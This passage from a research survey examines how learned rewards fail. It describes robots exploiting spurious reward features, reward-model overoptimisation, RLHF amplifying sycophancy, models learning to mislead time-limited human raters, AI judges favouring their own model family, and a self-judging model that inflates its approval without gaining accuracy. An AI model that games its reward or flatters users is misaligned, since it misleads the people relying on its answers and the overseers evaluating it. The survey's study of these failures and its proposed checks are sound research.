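| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the unsuccessful policy, which was trained on the learned reward, achieved a higher return under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward. Poor policy training therefore does not explain the failures.

In the feeding task, nearly all the compared trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher reward for a smaller signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference becomes negative behind the head, so the robot could get more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the reward model relies on something that accompanies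 good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. High speed was slightly associated with high reward in the compared trajectories, and spinning took the speed far outside its usual range. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved this robot's performance, but did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was relevant. Hiding a relevant feature can make performance worse. When the feeding robot's reward model could not observe the food, the success rate fell from 97 to 4 percent because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it.

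Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted these problems poorly. Some models with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5 percent. Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between learned rewards and the true reward. Rewards learned from noisy rankings were closer to the true reward than those learned from error-free rankings when the distance was measured on the compared trajectories, but farther from it on the trajectories the trained policy produced. A useful test set must therefore include the trained policy's trajectories.

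### Why low training error does not guarantee a good policy

No fixed level of accuracy on comparisons guarantees a good policy. Suppose a disastrous trajectory appears in one comparison out of 10,000. A reward model that orders all other trajectories correctly but gives this one the highest score is at least 99.99 percent accurate. The policy that maximises the learned reward chooses the disastrous trajectory every time, so its regret, the true return it loses compared with the best policy, is as large as possible. If a developer requires higher accuracy, a rarer trajectory can cause the same failure.

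The argument fails if every possible trajectory appears often enough in the comparisons, because a small enough error then rules out serious mistakes about any of them. Few training sets cover everything a language model could write, so developers also rely on the penalty for drifting from the original model. But the divergence of a policy that always produces the disastrous trajectory grows only logarithmically as that trajectory becomes rarer under the original model. It is 9.2 nats if the original model produces the trajectory once in 10,000 times, and 20.7 nats if it does so once in a billion. A penalty strong enough to rule out such a policy may also rule out much useful improvement.

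Recent theory therefore evaluates reward models by the policies trained on them. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the true reward that a trained policy loses, rather than the usual prediction error on the original model's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model with importance weights, which give more influence to comparisons that resemble the current policy's behaviour, but reweighting cannot supply information about trajectories missing from the comparisons.

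Full coverage of trajectories does not help if the reward is fitted under a wrong assumption about what the rankers judge. In their corridor example, Marklund and colleagues proved that the reward function with the lowest possible training loss on unlimited comparisons leads to the worst possible policy.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as a policy is optimised further against a learned reward. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human rankers and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its rankings and optimised a language model against them.

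The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the divergence from the original model, and let α and β be positive constants fitted to the data. The gain in gold reward was close to

d(α − βd) when choosing the best of n responses

d(α − β log d) when training with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to choices among up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not reach its peak any earlier. Penalising divergence had much the same effect as stopping training sooner.

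Independent normal errors slowed progress in the best-of-1,000 example but never reversed it, so they can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that large errors tend to occur in responses that are bad in other ways.

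Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes DPO and similar methods. It used another language model's judgments to measure quality.

### How much improvement comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M. They assumed that the qualities of different responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. If the policy may diverge from the original by at most K nats, they proved that

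average gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. No method of learning from the comparisons can exceed this limit.

The first part of the limit comes from the divergence. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses has a divergence of 5.9 nats, so it can gain at most 3.4 standard deviations. With perfect scores, it gains 3.2. The second part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the quality of the others, so the most the policy can do is find the best suitable response among those 2M. Aouad and colleagues also designed sets of comparisons for which a policy comes within a constant factor of the limit.

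When data are the constraint, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit by only about 41 percent. The permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller divergence wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the ranker. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and found the number of candidates at which the gold reward peaked. The square root of log M accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak reward. It still fitted well when simulated ranker noise made a third of the labels wrong. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well.

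The experiment measures the best case, because the researchers used the gold reward to find the peak. A developer has no gold reward and must guess when to stop optimising. The gold model's preferences were also correct by definition, so the experiment could not measure errors made by the rankers.

### Errors that more comparisons correct

A learned score can be wrong because of estimation error or because of errors the rankers share. Estimation error arises when there are too few comparisons or the reward model fits them badly, and it would change if the developer collected new comparisons and trained the model again. Errors the rankers share, such as a bias towards confident answers, would stay the same.

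A retest can measure estimation error. In the best-of-1,000 example, the winner scores 4.6 and has a quality of 2.3. Suppose the developer collects many fresh comparisons of this trajectory and calculates a new score from them alone. The new score will average 2.3 if all the error came from estimation, but 4.6 again if the rankers share the error.

More comparisons therefore reduce only the estimation error. If that accounts for three quarters of the error variance in the example and shared error accounts for the rest, unlimited comparisons would raise the winner's quality from 2.3 to 2.9. Reaching 3.2 would require better judgments.

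### Sycophancy as a shared error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a shared error in chatbot training. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. If rankers slightly favour agreement, the reward model learns this preference and training amplifies it.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 30 percent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Rankers prefer agreement to correction 60 percent of the time. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry model gives agreement an extra reward of log(60/40), or about 0.4055. Training with a penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by e^4.055, or about 58. The trained model agrees 96 percent of the time, although 40 percent of the rankers' judgments favoured correction.

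Shapira and colleagues proved that weak optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Agreeing responses have the higher average when the average log-odds of rankers preferring agreement are positive, assuming the model fits their preferences. Under strong optimisation, the highest rewards matter more than the average, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting responses have the higher average. Training has little effect if the original model almost always gives the same kind of response.

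To see how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief, the researchers added such beliefs to questions with known answers. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward for about 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made the chatbot more sycophantic on these prompts as the number of candidates grew, and less sycophantic on the rest.

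Whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy therefore depends on the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward for agreeing responses would stop training from increasing sycophancy, while changing the trained policy as little as possible. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting when a response agrees with a false belief, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as it exploits the reward model's.

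Sycophancy is one way that training can raise approval without making answers more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with standard methods and asked people with limited time to judge the answers. People approved of more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct, and people were worse at recognising the wrong ones. Repeating the comparisons with similar rankers would have confirmed the apparent improvement. Only independent knowledge of the correct answers revealed the problem.

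### Close comparisons and drifting origins

As training progresses, trajectories from successive policies often become similar in quality, and preferences between them approach 50 percent. With a Bradley-Terry gap of 1, about 20 judgments can estimate the gap with a standard error of half its size. A gap of 0.1 gives a preference of 52.5 percent and requires about 1,600 judgments for the same relative precision. Each judgment is more informative when the pair is close, but not by enough to make up for the smaller gap.

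Shared errors also matter more for close pairs. If rankers give confident answers a bonus of 0.2, they will still recognise an answer that is better by 1. But if the confident answer is worse by only 0.1, most judgments will favour it. The developer may see rankers consistently prefer each new policy while quality declines slightly every round.

The scale's origin can also drift. Suppose the average quality of a policy's trajectories is 0 in the first round, 1 in the second and 0.6 in the third. If rankers compare only trajectories from the same round, and the developer sets each round's average reward to 0, the rewards will not show the decline in the third round. Ford's condition fails here because no comparisons connect the rounds.

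Comparing each policy with the previous one reconnects the rounds, but errors accumulate. If each comparison between rounds has a standard error of 0.1, the total change after 16 rounds has a standard error of 0.4. Comparing every policy with the same set of anchor trajectories keeps the standard error near 0.1 and reveals the decline in the example. The policy's win rate against anchors of quality 0 rises from 50 to 73 percent and then falls to 65 percent.

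An anchor becomes less useful as policies improve. A trajectory that is better by 4 wins 98 percent of comparisons with the anchor, and each judgment gives about one fourteenth as much information about the gap as a comparison of two equally good trajectories. Developers therefore need to add better anchors over time and compare them repeatedly with the old ones. Unlike anchor thresholds, trajectory anchors fix only the origin of the reward scale, and its unit still depends on the rankers' noise.

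### Agents trained against one another

When agents compete in a game, the result of each match can replace the ranker's judgment. This removes human error but can make a single scale useless. Suppose a strategy game has three styles of play, where attacking beats expanding, expanding beats defending, and defending beats attacking, each 90 percent of the time.

A developer starts with an attacking agent and trains each new agent to beat the previous one. The second agent learns to defend, the third to expand and the fourth to attack again. Each new agent wins 90 percent of its matches against its predecessor, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 2.2. Adding up these gaps gives the fourth agent a score 6.6 higher than the first, although the two play identically.

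Such cycles might be rare among randomly chosen strategies, but training makes them more likely because each agent searches for strategies that its current opponent handles badly. The same can happen when a language model learns to beat its own earlier versions, as judged by rankers with cyclic preferences.

Having every agent play every other doesn't produce a useful scale either. The three styles receive equal scores, as in the earlier 70 percent cycle, and these scores depend on which agents take part. If a second expanding agent joins, the attacker's average win rate rises from 50 to 63 percent and the defender's falls to 37 percent, so the attacker now has the highest score even though none of the original agents has changed.

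Playing each new agent against all its predecessors reveals the cycle, because the fourth agent wins only half its matches against the first. The developer should report the full table of win rates, or results against a fixed and varied set of opponents, instead of a single rating. A score against fixed opponents measures performance only against them, since an agent can learn to exploit their particular weaknesses. If the task has an outside measure of success, such as the number of parcels delivered, the developer can also track that.

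### Collecting comparisons in rounds

Fresh comparisons of each new policy correct many of these problems. A practical procedure has six steps.

1. Before training, set aside anchor trajectories that range from poor to excellent. Choose a check of quality that does not use the rankers' preferences, such as hidden software tests, questions with known answers, or experts with plenty of time.
2. Train the policy for a limited distance from the original model. Sample some of its trajectories at random and others because they have very high learned rewards.
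3. Ask rankers to compare the new trajectories with each other, with those of the previous policy and with the anchors. Repeat some comparisons between anchors. If preferences between them change, the rankers or their standards have changed.
4. Fit a new reward model to the comparisons from all rounds, and test it on comparisons from the new policy that it has not seen.
5. Apply the independent check to a random sample of the policy's trajectories.
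6. Stop if the learned reward rises but the independent check shows no clear improvement. Keep the last policy that clearly improved.

The developer should set the size of the check and the stopping rule in advance. With 400 pass-or-fail trajectories per policy and a pass rate near 50 percent, the difference between two policies has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a real improvement of 3 points would often go unnoticed. Choosing the policy with the best check result also favours policies whose results are too high by chance. If ten policies are equally good and each result has a standard error of 0.1, the best result will overstate quality by about 0.15 on average. Checking the chosen policy again on new trajectories removes this bias.

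Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. They assumed that α and β stay constant and that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k. The total gain is then

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Dividing the same distance into k rounds therefore adds βd log k, so the benefit grows slowly with the number of rounds. The α term doesn't change. Gao and colleagues interpret that term as including the loss from selecting for noise, which the extra rounds would not reduce.

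In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model with 410 million parameters for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to rank responses. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold reward became negative when the policy moved far from the original, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

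Fitting the reward model to all the comparisons worked better than using only the latest round or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not work as well when the models were small, although some ways of combining larger ones came close. Restarting each round from the original language model was also safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. However, restarting limits how far the policy can improve over many rounds.

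Repeated rounds cannot correct errors that rankers share, and these experiments could not reveal such errors because the gold model was right by definition. The independent check is the main protection against shared errors, but it is hardest to find for the tasks that most need human judgment. If a task has a complete check that is easy to run, the developer can train on it directly and hardly needs comparisons. A partial check can also mislead if developers keep adjusting training until the policy passes. Gao and colleagues warn that their results come from models too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and may not hold for models that can. The procedure also does not address rankers who deliberately misreport their preferences.

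## Rankings by agents with a stake in the result

The people or agents involved in a ranking can have a stake in its result. For example, a company may deploy whichever of two agents wins more comparisons, and a ranker may care which policy the comparisons produce. These stakes can influence how hard contestants try and how rankers answer.

### Contestants who choose their scores

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied firms that pay by rank, as when vice-presidents compete to become president. Each worker's output is effort plus random noise, and the worker with the higher output wins the larger prize. This is Thurstone's model with effort as the score, except that the workers choose their own scores.

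Suppose two equally able contestants have independent normal noise with a variance of 1, and an effort of e costs e²/2. The winner's prize exceeds the loser's by W. If the contestants choose efforts e_1 and e_2, the first can expect to gain, on top of the loser's prize,

W Φ((e_1 − e_2)/√2) − e_1²/2

A little more effort raises the chance of winning at a rate equal to the density of the noise difference at e_1 − e_2. At the best effort, W times this density equals the marginal cost, which is e_1. In equilibrium equal contestants make equal efforts, so the relevant density is the one at zero, 1/(2√π) = 0.282, and

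e = 0.282 W

Each contestant's effort is 1.13 when the prize gap is 4 and 2.26 when it is 8. Each wins half the time either way, so a Thurstone fit gives them equal scores and does not show that effort doubled. They would also split the wins evenly if they secretly agreed not to try, which Lazear and Rosen rule out by assumption. Comparing their output with a fixed anchor would reveal the difference in effort. Against an anchor with a quality of 0 and the same noise, each would win 79 percent of the time with the smaller prize gap and 94 percent with the larger.

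The prize also affects the results when abilities differ. If the second contestant finds effort twice as burdensome, the first tries twice as hard and wins 65 percent of the time with a prize gap of 4 and 74 percent with a gap of 8. The fitted score gap rises from 0.53 to 0.92, although neither contestant's ability changes. The ranking therefore measures the difference in effort under one prize scheme, not the level of effort or ability.

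In Thurstone's model, noise sets the unit of the scale, but here it also affects the contestants' behavior, since halving its standard deviation doubles their effort. If there is too little noise for the size of the prize, the equilibrium disappears. At a prize gap of 13, the formula gives an effort that costs 6.7, while an even chance of winning 13 is worth only 6.5, so each contestant would do better to give up. Lazear and Rosen noted that the statistics of paired comparisons did not help with their problem, because that field deals with "samples from fixed populations".

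### Rankers who want a particular policy

Suppose two rankers compare responses A and B equally often. The first values A 1 unit more than B, and the second values B 0.5 units more than A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first ranker's honest answers favour A 73 percent of the time and the second's favour A 38 percent of the time, so the pooled preference for A is 55 percent and the developer chooses A. If the second ranker always answers B instead, the pooled preference for A falls to 37 percent and the developer chooses B, which leaves the second ranker 0.5 units better off and the first 1 unit worse off.

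The first ranker can respond by always answering A, which brings the pooled preference to 50 percent. That figure doesn't show how much either ranker cares. The fitted reward now reflects each ranker's best reply to the other and to the developer's rule for combining answers.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved a general version for pooled Bradley-Terry data. They assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the trained model chooses between options with the fitted probabilities. Under these assumptions, a ranker always gains by exaggerating, and no report is best because a larger exaggeration always does slightly better. A ranker's noise is therefore no longer a neutral unit for measuring reward, since someone who answers the same way every time may care a lot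 or may only want more influence.

Rankers can also gain by misreporting the order of their preferences. In the earlier Borda example, the fitted model put B first, although 60 percent of rankers ordered the trajectories A, B, C. If that majority reports A, C, B instead, B's average win rate falls from 70 to 40 percent, and A comes first with 60 percent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators can act strategically once they understand the rule for combining their answers.

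### Methods that remove the reason to lie

A learning method is strategyproof if no ranker can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether such a method can also produce good policies. In the paper's model, each of k rankers has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features, and judges a fixed set of n pairs of trajectories. Answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, but a strategic ranker can answer as if their weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average return across rankers, and does not pay rankers to be honest.

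Rankers can manipulate existing methods by misreporting their preferences. In one example, the first ranker cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Response A has half a unit of each feature, while B has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. A gives the two rankers a higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. But if the first ranker pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, this cancels out the second ranker's weight on feature 2, and the method chooses B. The first ranker's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

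Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k rankers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average return, however much data it has. The proof relies on a theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either can be terrible for most of the group.

The proposed method is approximately strategyproof under additional assumptions. It fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each ranker and takes the median weight for each feature across rankers. Because the estimated weights are uncertain, it scores each policy under the least favourable medians that the rankers' plausible weights could produce, and picks the policy with the highest score.

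The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose a third ranker joins the first example and values A 0.2 more than B. The three gaps are 1, 0.2 and −0.5, with a median of 0.2, so the developer chooses A. The median stays at 0.2 even if the ranker who prefers B reports a gap of −100. If the developer pooled the answers instead, that ranker could lower the preference for A from 55 to 43 percent by always answering B, which would change the choice.

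The most a ranker can gain by lying is proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features and κ measures how poorly the ranker's comparisons cover the possible policies. The comparisons must cover all of these policies, not just the best one, because a false report could lead the method to choose any of them. The guarantee also requires that policies can vary the average level of each feature independently, which they can't if, for example, more detailed answers are always longer.

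The method loses less average return with more rankers and more comparisons per ranker, but only if the median of the rankers' weights approaches their average. In the college chatbot example, information about the Pell Grant raises average utility but lowers the median user's utility, so a median rule would leave it out no matter how many users took part.

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider the simpler remedy of recording only which option each ranker prefers and holding a separate vote on each question. With two options per question, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. When rankers answer without noise, pooled learning approaches such a rule, behaving as if it picked a ranker at random for each question and followed that person's answer. In the worst case this achieves almost none of the possible benefit, because the votes don't record how much people care. But the loss was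 limited on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes, such as Bayesian truth serum, that pay for honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for ways to weight workers' answers over time so that honest workers gain more long-term influence or pay than those who misreport.

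### AI judges and their relatives

An AI judge whose errors favour outputs like its own can distort a ranking as a self-interested person would, even if it has no goal. This bias is difficult to measure because the answers a judge prefers from its own model family may actually be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated bias from quality by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four families of language models compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers. The table shows how often judges favoured each family's answers, with ties counted as half.

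| Family | Judge from same family | Average of other judges | Difference, in points | Same judge's support for own family minus others, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |

The last column mostly reflects quality, and its correlation with the families' Bradley-Terry scores was 0.95. Used as a measure of bias, it makes Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, although their judges favoured their own families equally. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce the estimated preference of judges for their own families. Familiarity may explain part of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61 percent.

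Other results also suggest that self-preference is real but easy to overstate. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many apparent cases occur because weak judges make mistakes on hard questions. Correcting for this removed almost 99 percent of the measured self-preference on mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant bias on the general-knowledge test MMLU. *UDA* (2025) found that some models underrate their own answers. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured their own model family only slightly in an experiment with stories.

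The bias can also pass through training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured "student" models trained on another model's outputs. The average bias was 23.6 percent when the judge had produced the training data, 8.9 percent when a different model from the same series had, and 2.8 percent when a model from a different series had. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 models, found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can increase it.

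Training can amplify a small bias like this, as it does with sycophancy. In the data of Awuni and colleagues, belonging to the judge's family added about 0.27 to the log-odds. If a reward model gave the same bonus to a familiar style of answer, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would multiply the odds of that style by about 15.

### When a policy is its own judge

The connection is closest when one model both writes and judges the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its answers without seeing the solutions, and train on its own judgments. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Zhou checked the answers against the solutions but did not use the solutions in training.

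The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. The rise was not explained by a more lenient judge, since on a smaller set of problems the original model accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers written before training and 89 percent of those written afterwards. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the inflation did not occur.

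Using other judges helped only a little. A panel of three judges from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 44 percent of wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards. Having the judge write down its own answer before using the candidate's worked much better, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72 to 1 percent. Asking the judge to recompute the answer did not have this effect. The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that are easy to match, so it would be harder to apply to an essay.

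The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which limits this failure in accurate models. In a test with step-by-step reasoning, the model started at 84 percent accuracy and the gap was only 9 percentage points.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself has a similar problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model's most common answer drives the model towards that answer. If the correct answer is 15, but the model answers 12 in 40 percent of attempts and 15 in only 35 percent, it will end up always answering 12.

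If the judge is trained together with the policy, the meaning of the score can change as well. If training rewards both for the judge's approval, they get the maximum reward when the judge accepts everything, and the score no longer depends on answer quality. Some outside information is needed to tie the score to quality, though a little may be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations improved at first, but its accuracy later collapsed while its reward kept rising. Including known answers for 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse.

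### Why consistency does not establish honesty

A consistent, transitive ranking is evidence that some scale describes the answers, but not that the scale describes what the ranker believes. Suppose a ranker's true reward function is R, but the ranker answers exactly as someone with the reward function R′ would. The answers fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Honesty is not identifiable, in the sense used earlier, because even unlimited comparisons could not distinguish this ranker from an honest one whose true reward function is R′.

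Exaggeration even improves the results of some classical tests. If three trajectories have scores of 2, 1 and 0, an honest Bradley-Terry ranker who judges each pair once produces a cycle 13 percent of the time. A ranker who exaggerates every gap fivefold produces one about once in 11,000 times. The majority's false ranking in the Borda example, A over C over B, contains no cycle.

Agreement between rankers adds little reassurance if they share an interest or a weakness, as Zhou's panel did. Detecting dishonesty requires something to compare the ranker's answers with, such as the correct answer, the judgments of someone with different interests, or the same ranker's answers when the stakes are different.

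### Separation, audits and changing stakes

The simplest precaution is to keep rankers separate from anyone who benefits from the result. A developer can use judges from a different model family than the policy and keep the people who built an agent from ranking it. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google has published a method for auditing AI judges, partly because they may give higher scores to related models. Separation reduces the incentive for bias, but Zhou's experiment shows that it does not remove errors that unrelated judges share.

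An audit can include pairs in which the developer already knows the better item. The wrong answer should benefit the ranker in half of these pairs and not in the other half. If a ranker gets 25 percent of the first kind wrong but only 10 percent of the second, the difference points to bias instead of carelessness. With 100 pairs of each kind, this difference has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The two kinds must be equally difficult, and the ranker must not be able to recognise the audit. *Users as Annotators* (2025) applies a related idea to a chatbot's users, using known differences in performance between models to decide whose preferences to trust.

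The developer can also vary the stakes, for example by having rankers judge the same pairs twice, once knowing that their answers will affect training and once knowing that they will not. In the two-ranker example, the second ranker would choose B 62 percent of the time without a stake and every time with one. Twenty judgments in each condition would usually reveal the difference, but a ranker who suspects a test could give the same answers in both. To test contestants, the developer would vary the prize and compare their output with fixed anchors, because equal contestants split the wins whatever the prize.

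Anthropic tested whether its Claude models, acting as judges, rated transcripts more highly when told that Claude had written them. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. Because the test changes only the stated author, it would not detect a preference for familiar text.

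### Raters with little to gain

One objection is that most paid raters have no reason to manipulate a reward function. If everyone judges the same pairs, one rater among 1,000 can change a pooled preference rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Many raters also aren't expressing their own preferences. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that some are there to extend the designers' preferences to new cases.

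A strategyproof method can give up much of the possible benefit to prevent manipulation that nobody is attempting, which is a good reason not to treat every rater as a strategist. Protection is easier to justify when the rankers are users with a cause, companies comparing their own products with those of rivals, or a few specialists who judge all the questions on one topic. Paid raters also have reason to answer quickly if their pay depends on speed, or to guess the majority's view if it depends on agreement with other raters.

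When raters have little to gain, carelessness and the lack of a real opinion are probably bigger problems than dishonesty. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding any view, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. When the most inconsistent annotators were removed from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

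Classical consistency tests can help identify careless rankers because carelessness, unlike strategic exaggeration, tends to make answers less consistent. But if the group includes a few strategic rankers, removing the least consistent rankers would give the strategic ones more influence.
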